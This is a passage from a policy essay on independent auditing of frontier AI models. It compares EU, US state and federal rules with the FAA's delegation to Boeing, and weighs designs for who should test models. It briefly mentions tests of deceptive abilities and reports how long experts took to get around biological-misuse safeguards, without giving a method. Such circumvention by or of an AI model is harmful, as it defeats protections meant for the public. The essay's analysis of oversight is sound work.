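In a settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS. But the FAA had also made itself easier to deceive. According to the transportation department's inspector general, it delegated about a third of the certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing at first, and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. FAA engineers who had looked at the early version of MCAS did not properly review the final one. The House committee that investigated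 the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who did the FAA's work inside the company, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

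Certification has taken longer under the law. At the end of 2025 the FAA had still not certified the smallest and largest versions of the 737 MAX, years after Boeing had hoped to deliver them, although a problem with the engines' anti-icing system explains part of the delay. The law also didn't remove the pressure on Boeing's engineers. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against members of the unit.

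In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This is a sensible way to delegate because the inspectors keep doing the work themselves and can compare the faults they find with those Boeing's staff find.

### What do the AI rules ask for?

In these cases, public officials regained some of their ability to judge for themselves by opening files, buying cars and inspecting aircraft. Few of the AI rules adopted so far provide for similar direct checks.

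| Rule or pledge | Who must be assessed? | Who chooses and pays? | Who approves the assessor? | Who sees the report? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Some providers of high-risk systems | The provider, in most cases | A national authority | The provider, and authorities on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Nobody | The Commission's AI Office | The developer must reassess the risk, and the Commission can step in |
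| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The client | A state agency designates or registers it | The client | No set consequence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Nobody | The public and the state, with redactions | Possible fines if the developer broke the law or its own framework |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | The developer | Nobody | A committee of the developer's board reviews compliance | No penalty |

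The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies less than its resemblance to product law suggests. Most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as software for hiring or grading exams, need only the provider's own assessment. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, but even their providers can avoid a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards. If a biometric system that needs outside assessment is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a private firm. AI inside a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

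National authorities have been able to designate notified bodies under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The duties of high-risk providers were to start a year later, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives assessors extra time to qualify, which notified bodies for medical devices did not have, but it helps only if authorities use that time to examine the assessors.

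Frontier models fall under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but the developer decides who counts as suitable, and no public body keeps a list of approved evaluators. The AI Office does receive the developer's report on the model and any reports from outside evaluators.

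### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California's laws regulate the assessors but not the developers. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as they don't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance.

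The annual report will help the agency track who is doing the work, but it needn't include any findings about models, so an official could read the reports for years without learning whether any IVO is good at its job. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a practical way to borrow expertise, but the companies will help write the criteria for their own assessors.

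AB 1405 is stricter in one respect. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses "covered" for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, which in a covered audit would rule out the job talks that one of METR's evaluators had with Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced these fixed periods with a general rule against relationships that would impair independence, which is harder to enforce.

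The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check that they comply with it and with the Act's other requirements on safety reporting. The auditor gets any unredacted material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the material on site and can restrict its notes.

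This is mainly a compliance audit. The developer sets its own risk thresholds in the framework, and the auditor checks whether it followed them. A company that broke a few demanding rules could therefore fail an audit that a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor also has to assess internal controls in detail, so a good report may still reveal that a framework is too weak to be useful.

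No official has to approve the auditor. The Act asks for "demonstrated competence" and bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define either term, so it is unclear whether, for example, Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code would count as a financial interest in Anthropic. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That is only a slight exaggeration. Accountants can examine internal controls, and METR can examine models, but few organisations have done both at a frontier developer.

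Illinois officials may also struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because they don't get the full report. The developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even when they ask to see the report. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the body that designates assessors, and to a regulator or court when the developer has to correct something.

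Illinois can pay for expertise, because the Illinois General Assembly lets the agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act. Hiring two or three people who can question an auditor about its methods might be the best use of that money. The fines will add little pressure, because they cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even for the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

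Connecticut is starting with a pilot, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five assessors and a public policy institute then evaluates the programme (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). The bill became law in May (FastDemocracy, 2026). It replaced a similar plan, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) presented as a way to study whether outside verification could help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Five assessors are few enough for the department to get to know well. The evaluation will be more useful if someone repeats part of each assessor's work, since client satisfaction is poor evidence that the assessments are accurate.

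Other states are more tentative. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an assessor's licence if its methods become obsolete. This is a good provision because AI models may improve enough within a year to make a test too easy, but the attorney general's office would need staff who can recognise when a method is obsolete.

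### Washington's bill and the year-end deadline

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further than any of the state laws. The version introduced in July 2026 provides for assessments every six months and would have the Department of Commerce license the IVOs. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill in September and describes the bill as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators.

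Its sponsors have since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. It would set no binding federal safety standards, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The regulator's staff would have a demanding job, because without a fixed limit to compare with test results, they would have to decide case by case what is too dangerous, probably against the advice of a well-paid team from the developer.

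If Congress passes something like it, Illinois developers might not need two audits. The Illinois law lets the state accept compliance with a federal law instead, provided the federal audits are at least about as strict.

For now, the federal government relies on the White House accord of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also promised to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

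The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, a month after they hire the auditor. An auditor that starts on time may therefore have no standards to audit against for several weeks, and may be tempted to help write them and then judge its own work. The companies could avoid this by having the auditor spend January learning how their systems work.

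### Who should do the testing?

Lawmakers broadly agree that someone outside the developer should test frontier models, but they disagree about who. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists the main candidates: a network of private assessors, a single independent or semi-independent body, and a government body that approves AI systems before release. Evaluators embedded in the companies could work under any of these arrangements.

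Supporters of licensed private assessors point to the expertise that firms and non-profits already have. Several assessors can also try different methods, and a bad one can lose its licence without stopping all assessment. But licensing depends on how well the licensing office does its job. National authorities had designated PIP's notified body, as well as the bodies that later lost their designation. If developers choose among the licensees, assessors still face pressure to be lenient.

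Government testers don't need a developer's repeat business, and they can use secret information about weapons and hostile states. The United States already has some of this capacity in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers may give CAISI models with fewer safeguards, and specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings.

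The agreements are voluntary, however, and so are any improvements companies make in response to the results. A government institute is also exposed to politics. CAISI got its current name and new priorities in 2025, after a change of administration. Companies that compete with a president's allies may reasonably ask who will choose the tests.

The third proposal came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological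 and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

Such a body could pay industry salaries and start work sooner than a new federal agency. But FINRA's record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed warning signs of the frauds run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC's inspector general found that the SEC had also missed repeated warnings about Madoff, so industry favouritism doesn't fully explain the failures. Examiners at both organisations had plenty of legal power but often didn't understand what they were looking at or didn't follow it up.

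FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk annoying any one of them. An AI body might have six members. If they paid equal shares, one member's departure during the voluntary period would cut the body's budget by a sixth. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but that people still worry about board members' interests shifting over time. It also says that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

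Elon Musk has suggested that leading companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Competitors have the skill to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in 2025. Such testing is valuable as an occasional extra check, but it would be hard to defend as the main one, because a competitor gains from a harsh result, and two companies that test each other every few months also have a reason to be lenient.

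Combining designs looks more promising than relying on any single one. The Council on Foreign Relations would separate the writing of safety specifications from the testing tools and the evaluations. Developers would pay for shared tools that every evaluator could use, but would not fund the specifications. That would stop companies from buying influence over the definition of "safe", although the specifications would need another source of funding. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that present safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This overlooks CAISI's work but is otherwise close to accurate.

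The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the private assessors. This is an advantage over the state laws, because the people judging the assessors' competence would also test models themselves. The regulator could also keep some control over individual assessments. Kalkar and colleagues borrow an idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can decide when a firm needs a review by an independent expert, who may be private, and make the firm pay for it.

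### What a public institute can do for itself

A government can employ its own testers, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute. Britain set up the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It designs its own tests, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack, and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations.

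By the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in-house, which lets it compare them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, describes two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second. A private assessor working for one developer might have reported only that it broke the safeguards, which was true of both models. The institute could tell ministers that one developer's protection was much better than the other's, and that neither was good enough to stop a determined expert.

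Its staff could also read a private assessor's report critically. They know how much a better harness can raise a score, because they build harnesses, and they would notice if a red team had stopped too early. The FAA's office for Boeing lost much of this kind of knowledge when it stopped reviewing the details.

Checking private assessors would take only a small part of such an institute's staff time. Suppose developers commission 60 outside assessments a year, and the institute repeats the most important parts of one in ten, without telling assessors in advance which it will pick. If each repeat takes four people six weeks, all six would take 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time staff. The institute would learn which assessors to trust, and its staff would stay in practice at assessment.

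The institute has no legal power to demand an assessor's full report or even access to a model. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country and has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that these interests have changed a finding, but ministers negotiating over a new data centre may not welcome a critical finding. A law could give the institute guaranteed access, a fixed budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval.

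Even then, the institute could test a few dozen frontier models but not the thousands of products that companies build on them, so private assessors would still do most of the assessments. Britain could have the institute concentrate on testing for the most dangerous abilities and checking a sample of the assessors' reports. Smaller countries may not be able to afford even that on their own, but they could share testers, much as EU states send experts to one another's joint assessments of notified bodies.
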